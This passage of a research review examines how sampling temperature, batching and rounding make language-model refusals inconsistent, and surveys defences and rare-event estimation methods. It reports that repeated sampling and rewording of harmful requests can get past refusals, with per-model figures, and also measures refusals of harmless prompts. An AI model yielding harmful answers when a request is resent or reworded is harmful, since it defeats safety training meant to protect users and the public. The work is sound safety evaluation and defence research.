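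*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example using one prompt and Qwen3-8B. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the model produced the same text as it did alone until token 58, then diverged. Batches of 32 and 128 matched the original run throughout, so batching does not always change the output. The effect also depends on numerical precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and its results varied substantially with the 16-bit format BF16 but hardly at all with 32-bit numbers.

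In Larsen's study, which used batches of 32 and no special settings for reproducibility, Llama gave identical text under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests. Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Most differences in wording did not change the decision, since only 81 of Qwen 2.5's 876 requests (9.2%) changed label.

Inconsistent judging caused some of those 81 changes. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them (5.8%). For Llama, it did so for one of 643 such requests. The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the inconsistency.

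Nine is a minimum, because the check works only on identical responses. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would produce about 51 changes even if the model's decisions never changed. This estimate is rough, since responses that vary in wording may be harder or easier to label, but it suggests that well over half of Qwen 2.5's changes at temperature 0 could be labelling errors. No such check exists for Qwen 3, which had the highest rate at that temperature, or for Gemma.

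Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0 while varying how the server grouped requests. A review by hand found that only 17 of 63 suspected changes were real changes in behavior, about 0.16% of all comparisons. In most of the others, the model had refused in different words and the automatic scoring had misread the refusal. Only one person did the review, and the 0.16% isn't directly comparable with the 5% to 12% above because it counts individual comparisons rather than requests tried five times. The result is still consistent with the judge check.

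The genuine changes seem to come from rounding. Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases on a standard server, and 22 changed label again. None changed with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch.

### What the two judges disagreed about

Both judges labelled the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5, which allows a comparison over 35,005 responses.

| | Claude: refusal | Claude: partial | Claude: compliance |
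|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 70B: refusal** | 27,933 | 1,580 | 940 |
| **Llama 70B: partial** | 197 | 1,842 | 558 |
| **Llama 70B: compliance** | 6 | 532 | 1,417 |

They agreed on 89.1% of responses. But refusals make up most of the data, and two judges who handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as these two, would already agree about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

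κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) ≈ 0.62

An agreement score of 0.62 is substantial by the usual rule of thumb, but it is much less reassuring for full compliance, the rare label that matters most. The Llama judge applied that label to 1,955 responses (5.6%) and Claude applied it to 2,915 (8.3%), but they agreed on only 1,417. The gap between the judges is 2.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the 3.0% compliance rate at temperature 1.0. A small shift in compliance between temperatures is therefore weak evidence that the models became safer.

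The finding that labels change is better supported. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with a label change fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter can discard real changes on borderline responses and keep mistakes that both judges made, so the 9.3-point drop doesn't measure judge error. No human labelled a sample to check the judges.

### Small models and plain requests

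All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger models or to commercial ones with other safeguards. The requests were direct, without disguises meant to get around a refusal, and the models had no system prompt (the standing instructions a company usually gives its assistant). The study's advice to draw at least three responses per request is based only on Llama.

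The study used no temperature above 1, so the label changes show how much refusals vary when the sampling settings have not made unlikely tokens more likely.

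## Seven models at high temperatures, and a remedy at decoding time

Howard and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 1.0, Larsen's highest, 1.5 and 2.0 from seven open models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, Google's Gemma 4 in three sizes (E2B, E4B and 12B), and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also proposed a remedy that changes the decoding but not the model.

The 2,650 prompts came from three datasets that mix harmful requests with harmless ones. JailbreakBench supplied 100 of each and WildJailbreak 1,000 of each. XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, supplied 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Every model answered each prompt once with greedy decoding, then ten times at each temperature with different seeds. Truncation stayed on, so most of the output was readable even at T = 2.0. The team switched reasoning off and capped responses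 at 128 tokens.

Three small safety classifiers labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the study used the majority label. To check these labels, three members of the team labelled 50 responses by hand. The classifiers' majority label matched the human majority on 45 of them. The other five were refusals according to the classifiers but not the human majority, so the study may slightly overcount refusals.

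### Refusals lost at each temperature

The main measure, greedy-refusal preservation, is the share of sampled responses that are still refusals, counting only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding. Averaged over the 21 combinations of model and dataset, it was 96.8% at T = 1.0, 95.1% at T = 1.5 and 91.9% at T = 2.0, so about two fifths of the loss at T = 2.0 was already present at T = 1.0. At T = 2.0 it ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench.

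The models lost refusals at different temperatures. Llama kept at least 98.5% of its refusals on every dataset at T = 1.0 and at least 97.4% at T = 1.5, then dropped to about 92% at T = 2.0. Qwen2.5 had already lost 3% to 6% at T = 1.0 and declined slowly as the temperature rose further. Each model used its own truncation rule, so these results are not a clean comparison of their safety training. Qwen2.5's rule removes many more tokens than the Gemma models' rules, and Llama used a special rule because its default produced nonsense.

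Preservation is an average over individual responses. The next table instead counts a prompt if at least one of its ten responses is coherent and not a refusal.

| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
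| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

These figures are high, but lower than they would be if every prompt were equally likely to get a non-refusal. For Qwen2.5 at T = 2.0, 6.2% of responses to harmful prompts in this group were coherent non-refusals. If each prompt had a 6.2% chance on every attempt, about 47% of prompts would produce at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts. Only 25% did, even with the harmless prompts included. So a minority of prompts account for most of the coherent non-refusals, and the model refuses many others every time.

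### What a lost refusal can be

A lost refusal can be harmless, because some of the refused prompts were harmless and the model should have answered them. The refusal rates that Howard and colleagues report, combined with the number of refused prompts, imply that 943 of the 8,512 greedy refusals (11%) were for harmless prompts. For Gemma-4-E2B the share is 17%. When sampling turns one of these refusals into an answer, the measure counts it as a failure even though the user is better off.

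Nonsensical responses also count as lost refusals in the preservation figures. This has little effect on the figures for Qwen2.5, since only 1.2% of its responses to the harmful prompts were degenerate or unclassifiable at T = 2.0. For Qwen3.8 on WildJailbreak, where preservation was lowest, the nonsense rate reached 7.2%, so nonsense may account for a good part of the apparent loss of refusals.

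Some coherent non-refusals may not help anyone either. Under the instructions for the human check, non-refusals included responses that called the request impossible and attempts full of warnings.

The study does not report how many lost refusals overall led to harmful answers. For prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at T = 2.0 were harmful. This is reassuring for prompts the models already answered, but it is weak evidence about prompts they refused. The only evidence on refused prompts comes from 31 cases in which the greedy response began as if to comply and later declined. At T = 2.0, 104 of the 310 samples for these prompts were coherent non-refusals, and the judges rated 31 of the 310 harmful. At most three in ten of those non-refusals were therefore harmful, but the prompts are too few and too unusual to support an estimate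 for other refused prompts.

### Refusals gained

Another problem is that the measure includes only prompts that greedy decoding refused, so it counts the refusals lost under sampling but not those gained. Suppose greedy decoding refuses 50 of 100 borderline prompts and answers the other 50, and sampling turns 20 of the refusals into answers and 20 of the answers into refusals. The model would still refuse 50 prompts, but preservation would be 60%.

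With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts. In an average run at T = 2.0, it no longer refused about 76 of these, but it refused about 41 others that it had answered with greedy decoding. The refusal rate therefore fell from 78.4% to 75.7%, a net loss of 35 refusals. This drop of 2.7 percentage points is much less alarming than the loss of 7.5% of the greedy refusals.

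Across all seven models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 83.2% under greedy decoding to 79.7% at T = 2.0, again with nonsense counted as a failure to refuse. The rate fell by 8.7 points for Qwen3.8 and by less than one point for Gemma-4-12B.

Refusals of harmless prompts also changed in both directions. Gemma-4-E4B answered 71% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts under greedy decoding and 76.6% at T = 2.0, so sampling undid some mistaken refusals. On XSTest, however, Qwen3.8 refused 5.6% of the harmless prompts under greedy decoding and at least 10% at T = 2.0, even if we assume the highest rate of nonsense found in the study.

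The net change is a better measure of how safe a service is on average. Preservation is still useful to an operator who has tested a model with greedy decoding and wants to know how many of the refusals will hold. It also matters if users can ask repeatedly, because a refusal gained on one prompt doesn't stop the model from answering another.

### Leaving the usual opening

Howard and colleagues examined whether Qwen2.5's refusals depend on their first few words. Under greedy decoding, the model refused 91 harmful JailbreakBench prompts, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2.0, 43% of samples for those 91 prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5 kept about 93% of its JailbreakBench refusals at that temperature, so most departures still ended in a refusal with different wording.

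The same change appears in all three datasets. Among Qwen2.5's sampled refusals of harmful prompts, the share with a standard opening fell from 76% at T = 1.0 to 51% at T = 2.0. More of them began by stating the assistant's purpose or advising against the idea. A test based only on the usual phrases would have misclassified many of these as compliance.

The team also looked at features inside the network that tend to be active during refusals. One was active at 49% of the first four token positions at T = 1.0 and at 41% at T = 2.0, while comparison features barely changed. The drop came from samples whose opening differed from the greedy one, including some that refused in other words. It is hard to tell whether the lower activity makes refusals more fragile or only reflects the different wording.

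### Checking the greedy answer first

Refusal-gated decoding, the remedy in the study, relies on a model's greedy refusals tending to start in a few predictable ways. The operator first prepares a list of refusal openings for the model, combining standard phrases with openings learned from the model's own responses to a separate set of prompts. A learned opening stays on the list only if at least 98% of the responses that start with it are refusals. The procedure for each new request is as follows.

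1. The model reads the prompt, and the software stores the results of that work so that it need not repeat it.
2. The model starts a greedy response, called the probe. The user doesn't see it yet.
3. As the probe grows, the software compares it with the list. "I" could still become "I cannot", so the probe continues. If the next word is "think", no refusal on the list fits any longer.
4. If nothing fits, the software discards the probe, goes back to the end of the prompt and samples a new response at the chosen temperature.
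5. If the probe continues to match a refusal opening, the user gets the greedy response.

The third step makes the method fast. Generating a full greedy response before the sampled one would take nearly twice as long as sampling alone, but most answers stop looking like a refusal almost at once. The discarded probes averaged 1.4 to 3.1 tokens, depending on the model. For prompts that greedy decoding answered, the check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time.

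Discarding the probe also helps preserve the quality of the sampled answers. If the software kept the first greedy words and sampled only what followed, answers to a prompt would start the same way each time. Instead, it samples from the prompt alone, so the answer comes from the same probabilities as it would without the check. At least 98.1% of the prompts that greedy decoding answered still went to ordinary sampling.

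At T = 2.0, average preservation rose from 91.9% to 98.3%. The effect on repeated attempts was larger. The share of refused prompts that produced a coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell from a range of 14.5% to 38.2% to a range of 1.5% to 11.9%. When the check catches a refusal, it returns the greedy text regardless of the seed, so asking again produces the same refusal, apart from rare rounding differences.

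The remaining losses come from refusals whose wording isn't on the list. The check missed 20% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals and 2.5% of Llama's. Qwen2.5 still refused about four fifths of the missed prompts when it sampled, so its final loss was 4.3%. Among the missed refusals from all seven models, 37% began by deflecting, for example with a statement of the assistant's purpose, and 26% began by objecting to the request. Another 25% refused explicitly in words that weren't on the list.

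A variant of the method first applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, and skips the check when the classifier is confident. Given one prompt that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier ranked the refused one higher more than 99% of the time. Preservation was about the same as with the basic method, and the added time fell to at most 0.5%. However, only Llama's figure of 0.2% includes the time to compute the internal states, which the team had computed in advance for the other six models.

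### Mistakes that the check keeps

The method depends on the greedy decision being right. If greedy decoding answers a harmful request, as it does for about 17% of the harmful prompts in these tests, the software samples as usual and adds no protection. If greedy decoding refuses a harmless request, the user can no longer get an answer by asking again.

Pooling the rates for the seven models shows the effect on both kinds of prompt. Nonsense counts as a failure in both columns.

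| Decoding | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| Sampling at T = 2.0 | 79.7% | 89.3% |
| Refusal-gated, T = 2.0 | 84.1% | 87.7% |

Models refuse more often with refusal-gated decoding than with greedy decoding on both kinds of prompt. The method keeps most greedy refusals, right or wrong, and sampling sometimes produces new refusals on the prompts sent to it. The worst case was Gemma-4-E4B, which answered 68.5% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts with refusal-gated decoding, compared with 76.6% with sampling alone.

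The rule also treats close decisions unevenly. If greedy decoding narrowly refuses a prompt, the user always gets a refusal, but if it narrowly answers, sampling may still refuse almost half the time. Howard and colleagues tried a softer version on Llama that continued toward a refusal if refusing tokens still had at least 5% of the probability. On WildJailbreak, this raised preservation at T = 2.0 from 98.5% to 99.3%. On JailbreakBench, however, the share of responses that refused or answered as the dataset called for fell from 89.4% to 84.0%, and the team kept the stricter rule.

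The tests don't cover models that reason before answering. These models can refuse so late that the software would need either a much longer probe or a signal from inside the network.

### Screening prompts and steering tokens

An operator could instead use a classifier to screen each prompt and send the suspicious ones to greedy decoding. Howard and colleagues tested three classifiers. Two are separate models, Meta's LlamaGuard-4 with 12 billion parameters and Shieldstral with 3 billion. The third, TPC, is a small probe that reads the internal state of the model it protects.

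Shieldstral and TPC preserved about as many refusals as refusal-gated decoding, but they sent many more answerable prompts to greedy decoding. Of the JailbreakBench prompts that greedy decoding answered, Shieldstral kept only 47% to 60% on ordinary sampling, and TPC kept 23% to 39%. The rest still got an answer, but without the variety that a higher temperature is meant to provide. LlamaGuard-4 added 4.5% to 18.7% to the response time, Shieldstral added 1.1% to 3.1%, and TPC added 0.6% to 1.8%. LlamaGuard-4 and Shieldstral also each needed a second graphics processor.

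Shieldstral did about as well as refusal-gated decoding, the new method, at just refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With Shieldstral, 83.1% of harmful prompts were refused and 89.1% of harmless ones were answered, pooled over the seven models at T = 2.0. This was one percentage point worse than refusal-gated decoding on harmful prompts and 1.4 points better on harmless ones. These small differences call for some caution because Shieldstral was also one of the three judges, and another judge had labelled the examples from which refusal-gated decoding learned its openings.

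*SafeDecoding*, an older method, steers the first tokens of every response. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that when disguised harmful requests get past a model's refusal, refusal tokens are usually still among the most probable, though less probable than compliant ones. Their method therefore makes an unlikely refusal more likely, whereas refusal-gated decoding protects a refusal that is already the most likely response.

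It needs a second copy of the model, the expert, with extra training on refusals. For the first two tokens, the software combines the two models' probabilities as

P(x) = p(x) + α × (p′(x) − p(x))

where p(x) is the original model's probability for token x, p′(x) is the expert's, and α is 3. Only tokens that rank high in both models take part, and the software rescales the results to add up to one. If the original gives a refusing token 40% and the expert gives it 55%, the combined probability is 40% + 3 × 15%, or 85%. After two tokens, the original model continues alone.

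On Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model with weak safety training, the method cut the success rates of six kinds of disguised request from between 40% and 100% to between 0% and 9%. Xu and colleagues counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, and used greedy decoding after the steered tokens. With top-p sampling the defence was slightly weaker, because sampling could still pick harmful tokens that the method had made less likely. In 31 of 250 responses, the model began with a refusal and then agreed, which steering two tokens can't prevent.

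Howard and colleagues compared *SafeDecoding* with refusal-gated decoding on Llama-3.1-8B at T = 2.0. Both methods preserved a similar share of the refusals the model gives under greedy decoding, but *SafeDecoding* refused more prompts overall. On WildJailbreak, *SafeDecoding* refused 93% of harmful prompts and answered 71% of harmless ones, while refusal-gated decoding refused 76% and answered 92%. On JailbreakBench, *SafeDecoding* answered only 34% of the harmless prompts, compared with 86% for refusal-gated decoding. *SafeDecoding*'s expert model had been trained on the earlier Llama 3, which may have made its result worse. Even so, the comparison shows that a method can greatly change how willing a model is to answer by changing two tokens.

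### Who sets the temperature

These defences run in the software around the model, so they protect a service only if its operator installs them. Someone who downloads an open model can leave them out and choose any temperature. Open models therefore still need safety training that holds up across sampling settings.

A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse to let customers change the sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, as Claude Opus 4.7 already did. OpenAI has similar restrictions on some models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes an error message according to which GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1. But a table that a user compiled in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*,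 lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off.

Fixing the temperature at 1 rules out higher settings, but the model still samples, and customers can resend the same request. Across the seven open models, ten samples at T = 1.0 produced at least one coherent non-refusal on 3% to 17% of the prompts that greedy decoding had refused.

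## Ten thousand answers to the same request

Howard and colleagues drew ten samples per request at each temperature, which is enough to reveal only failures that happen fairly often. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and sampled the responses at a temperature of 1.0. The requests were direct, with no jailbreak (wording designed to get around a refusal). Each model also answered every request once with greedy decoding.

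The judge was a small language model trained to score how much a response helps with the harmful request, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Responses that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
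| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Olmo gave a harmful answer to one of 313 requests. With sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 56 of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from 5 to about 230.

These failures appeared without a raised temperature, so forbidding higher temperatures doesn't remove them. Truncation might remove some, because top-p at 0.9 keeps only the refusing token when that token has more than 90% of the probability. A service with strict truncation could therefore do better than the right-hand column shows.

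A request counts toward Llama's 74.0% if at least one of the 10,000 answers to it is harmful, so the share of answers that are harmful may be much lower.

### Rankings that change with the number of samples

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are equally safe under greedy decoding. With a moderate number of samples, Llama looks safer. In a smaller test with 100 requests and 100 samples each, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests and Qwen to 17%. After about 1,000 samples per request the order reverses, and at 10,000 Llama is ten points worse.

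This can happen when one model fails often on a few requests and the other fails rarely on many. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 20% of requests in 5% of attempts, and always refuses the other 80%. Model B can fail on 75% of requests, but only once in 2,000 attempts at each.

| Attempts per request | Model A, requests with a failure | Model B, requests with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.4% |
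| 1,000 | 20% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 74% |

If every user asks once, model A gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and model B less than 0.04% of the time, so model B is about 27 times safer, even though it looks far worse in the last row. The last row matters more if the worry is one person willing to ask thousands of times.

### False alarms in three million labels

The judge had to label more than three million responses for each model, and its mistakes add up in the same way as the model's. If it wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, a request that the model always refuses has a 63% chance of being counted as a failure after 10,000 draws. The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million to bring that down to 1%. Harmful responses that the judge misses don't balance out these false alarms, because a request with several harmful answers counts as a failure even if the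 judge misses most of them.

Angell and colleagues set a fairly high cut-off and list the judge as a possible source of error, but they don't measure its false-alarm rate. Their results put a rough upper limit on it. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate of two in 100,000 answers would account for the entire 18% of requests flagged for Olmo. The same rate could not produce Llama's 74.0%. But Llama words its refusals differently, and the judge may well make more mistakes on them, so it is hard to say how many of the 230 requests really failed.

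### From a failure rate to failures per day

Someone running a service needs to know the per-attempt failure probability, p, more than the share of requests that ever fail. With n requests a day, the expected number of failures is n × p. In the earlier example, a million requests a day at one in a million each gave one expected failure a day and a 63% chance of at least one (37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more). Over a week, the expected number is seven, and the chance of no failures is below one in a thousand. Reducing the chance of any failure in a day to 1% would require a p of about one in 100 million.

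Real requests don't all carry the same risk. Suppose 999,000 of the million daily requests carry no risk, and the other 1,000 each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The service can still expect one failure a day, because the expected number depends only on the average failure rate. But the operator has a much easier problem, because all the risk comes from a thousandth of the traffic.

Ordinary testing has trouble measuring such low rates. If 10,000 samples for a request contain no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate would produce no harmful answer in 10,000 samples about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million requests a day would produce about 300 harmful answers a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, a tester would need about three million samples for each request, with no harmful answer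 among them.

### Sampling from a different model

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw responses from a comparison model that is more prone to harmful answers, then correct for having used the wrong model. Let p(x) now be the probability that the model under test gives response x, and q(x) the probability that the comparison model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 if not. With k responses from the comparison model, the estimate is

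P(harmful) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Each harmful response gets the weight p/q. If the comparison model is a thousand times more likely to give that response than the model under test, it counts for a thousandth. On average the q's cancel and the estimate equals the true probability, provided the comparison model can produce every harmful response the other model can. The method works because p is easy to compute even for a very rare response. We run the finished response through the model under test and multiply the token probabilities, so that model never has to produce it.

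Here is an invented request with only three possible responses. The model under test gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

| Response | Model under test | Even comparison model | Uneven comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.002% | 10% | 49.9% |
| Harmful answer B | 0.008% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 50% |

Both harmful answers are 5,000 times more likely in the even comparison model than in the model under test, so each gets a weight of 0.0002. A hundred samples from the comparison model contain about 50 harmful answers, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100, or 0.01%, which is correct. A hundred samples from the model under test would almost certainly contain no harmful answers.

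The uneven model also gives harmful answers half the time, but nearly all of them are answer A. About 90% of runs with 100 samples contain no B and give an estimate of about 0.002%, a fifth of the true value. When one B appears, its weight of 0.08 raises the estimate to about 0.08%, eight times the true value. The average over many runs is still right, but someone who does only one run will probably conclude that the model is five times safer than it is.

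Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates these two sources of error. If μ is the true probability and r is the comparison model's rate of harmful answers, the variance of an estimate from N samples is

(μ² / N) × [ (1 − r) / r + χ² / r ]

The first term is large when harmful answers are still scarce in the comparison model. The χ² in the second term measures how much the mix of harmful answers differs between the two models, and is zero when the mix is the same. The bracket is 1 for the even model, about 639 for the uneven one, and about 10,000 for plain sampling from the model under test. Sampling from the uneven model therefore takes only about a sixteenth as many samples as plain sampling to reach the same variance, although most short runs give estimates that are too low.

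The two models are hard to match evenly on long responses because the weight of a response is a product over all its tokens. If each of 200 tokens is 3% more likely under the model under test than under the comparison model, the weight is 1.03²⁰⁰, or about 370, compared with 1 if the models agreed. Angell and colleagues deal with this by keeping the comparison model close to the original. They tried a range of candidates on a tenth of the requests and used the one that best matched the harmful answers the original model would give.

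### How far the estimates can be trusted

With 1,000 samples per request, the importance-sampling estimates mostly agreed with the rates from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for two other faults, flattery and invented facts, each tested on 20 leading but harmless questions. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was largest where the fault was rarest.

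This agreement doesn't show whether the judge was accurate, since the same judge labelled both sets of responses. It also covers only failures common enough to appear in 10,000 samples. The team left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer, and the remaining reference rates are rough. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the published estimates are far too low for this check to confirm. The lowest, for one request to Phi-4, is five in a trillion, and a figure that low is probably best read as "too rare to measure".

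Yang and colleagues also point out that Angell's method uses harmful examples to build and tune the comparison model, and these may be very hard to find when failures are rare enough. Their own method uses a training signal that requires no examples of the rare event. They tested it on more than 300 events with independently measured probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In the settings that were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even when training was included.

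The estimates are less accurate than the saving suggests. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for those rarest events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That can still be useful when the alternative is an estimate of zero. But the tests used GPT-2 and a small version of Gemma 2, and events such as a particular token appearing in the text, so it is still unknown whether the method works as well for harmful answers from a model with safety training. Other sampling methods can be unstable too. In one comparison in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), the estimates ranged from about 5 to 13 in 100,000, depending on which internal signal guided the search, and the reported spread was usually larger than the estimate.

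Extrapolation doesn't need the weights. It mixes a model with a version that refuses less often, measures how often several mixtures comply, and extends the trend to estimate the original model's compliance rate. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over equal steps, two more steps would put it at 0.001%. On Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line.

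In 2026, researchers tested this on *HarmBench* requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation predicted this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and better than importance sampling. The test only required separating the requests the model would answer from those it wouldn't, which is easier than estimating each probability accurately. The straight line is also only an observed pattern. If the original model's rare failures differ in kind from those of the less cautious version, the mixtures may hardly show them, and the extrapolated rate will then be too low.

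All these methods need the model's own token probabilities, and the ones that use a comparison model also need access to its internals. A company can use them on its own models, but outside testers usually can't use them on commercial ones. Angell and colleagues tested only single requests to models that don't write out their reasoning first. They sketch an extension to reasoning models and longer conversations, where the weights would cover more tokens and presumably be harder to keep stable.

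### The same request in other words

A failure probability applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without asking it to make them more likely to succeed. Grok-3 refused to rewrite the other four, which concerned biological risks. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each version.

Rewording a request often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. Llama-3.1-8B's estimate for the same request rose from about one in 8 million to 28%.

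The worst of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, simply because it is the one that was picked. So it matters that the team then drew fresh samples, 100 per request, from the models themselves:

| Model | Original wording, requests with a harmful answer | Worst rewrite, requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

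The effect is real, at least as this judge scores it, but some of it may come from a change in meaning. The team found the rewrites generally equivalent to the originals, but a few of the published examples are milder. One changes a question about beating up a neighbor into a question about confronting him.

Testing a single wording gives limited evidence about a request, because a model might refuse that wording a million times and still fail on a close paraphrase within a few attempts. Users choose their own words, so a service's expected number of failures is the sum, over all wordings, of how often each is used times its failure probability p. A few bad wordings can account for most of that sum.

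To predict how bad the worst new request will be, Angell and colleagues start from the share of test requests whose p is below some threshold. If that share is F, and n new requests come from the same source, the chance that at least one is above the threshold is

1 − Fⁿ

Suppose 1% of the test requests have a failure probability above 10%. Then F is 0.99, and a set of 100 new requests has about a 63% chance of including at least one that bad. The team estimated F from 30% of the rewrites and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they seem to have split the rewrites at random, which would put versions of nearly every request in both parts. In that case, the result shows that the method can make predictions for new wordings of familiar requests, which is much easier than making them for requests on new subjects.

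### Rare inputs under greedy decoding

A model can also fail rarely without random sampling, if only a few unusual inputs lead to the failure. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2024. They estimated the share of random inputs that lead to a particular output under greedy decoding, whereas Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and let the output vary.

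In the experiments described in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a "failure" meant that the model's next token was a chosen target. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal digits or unconnected English words. The targets came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, far too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

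Importance sampling did best here too, by drawing inputs that made the target more likely. Another method recorded the network's internal states on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to them, and calculated how much of its tail would produce the target. This was less accurate, but ARC is more interested in it because in some cases nobody can find an input that causes a failure. ARC's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

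Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question how this comparison treated estimates of zero. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest targets, so it returned zero, which would have received an infinitely bad score. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead used a score that stays finite at zero, so they could compare the raw estimates.

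They also tried a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If 10% of the states pass each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million, even though each stage is easy to observe.

The best method depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates and overestimates. Wu and Hilton's score gives a penalty of 6.7 points to an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 to one ten times too high. The older method based on internal states, which tends to overestimate, beat the new one on that score. When the penalties were about equal, the new method won on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer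 the method that tends to overestimate, as long as false alarms don't become so frequent that people ignore them.

Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest targets. They come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, so a one-in-a-billion target appeared only about four times, giving a standard error of nearly 50%. The experiments also differ greatly from tests of refusal. ARC points out that a filter could easily block a single bad token, whereas the behavior people worry about usually takes many tokens. Parulekar and Liu do not claim that their results apply to large models or realistic prompts.

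## Whether the counted failures are real

Every count of rare failures depends on the judge that labels the answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They sent each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times without changing the wording, using a temperature of 0.8, top-k of 40 and top-p of 0.9. Three automatic judges assessed the answers, and one author read through them as an informal check.

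| Judge | Attack success rate, one answer per request | Attack success rate, 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 0% | 50% |
| One author's reading | not reported | about 42% |

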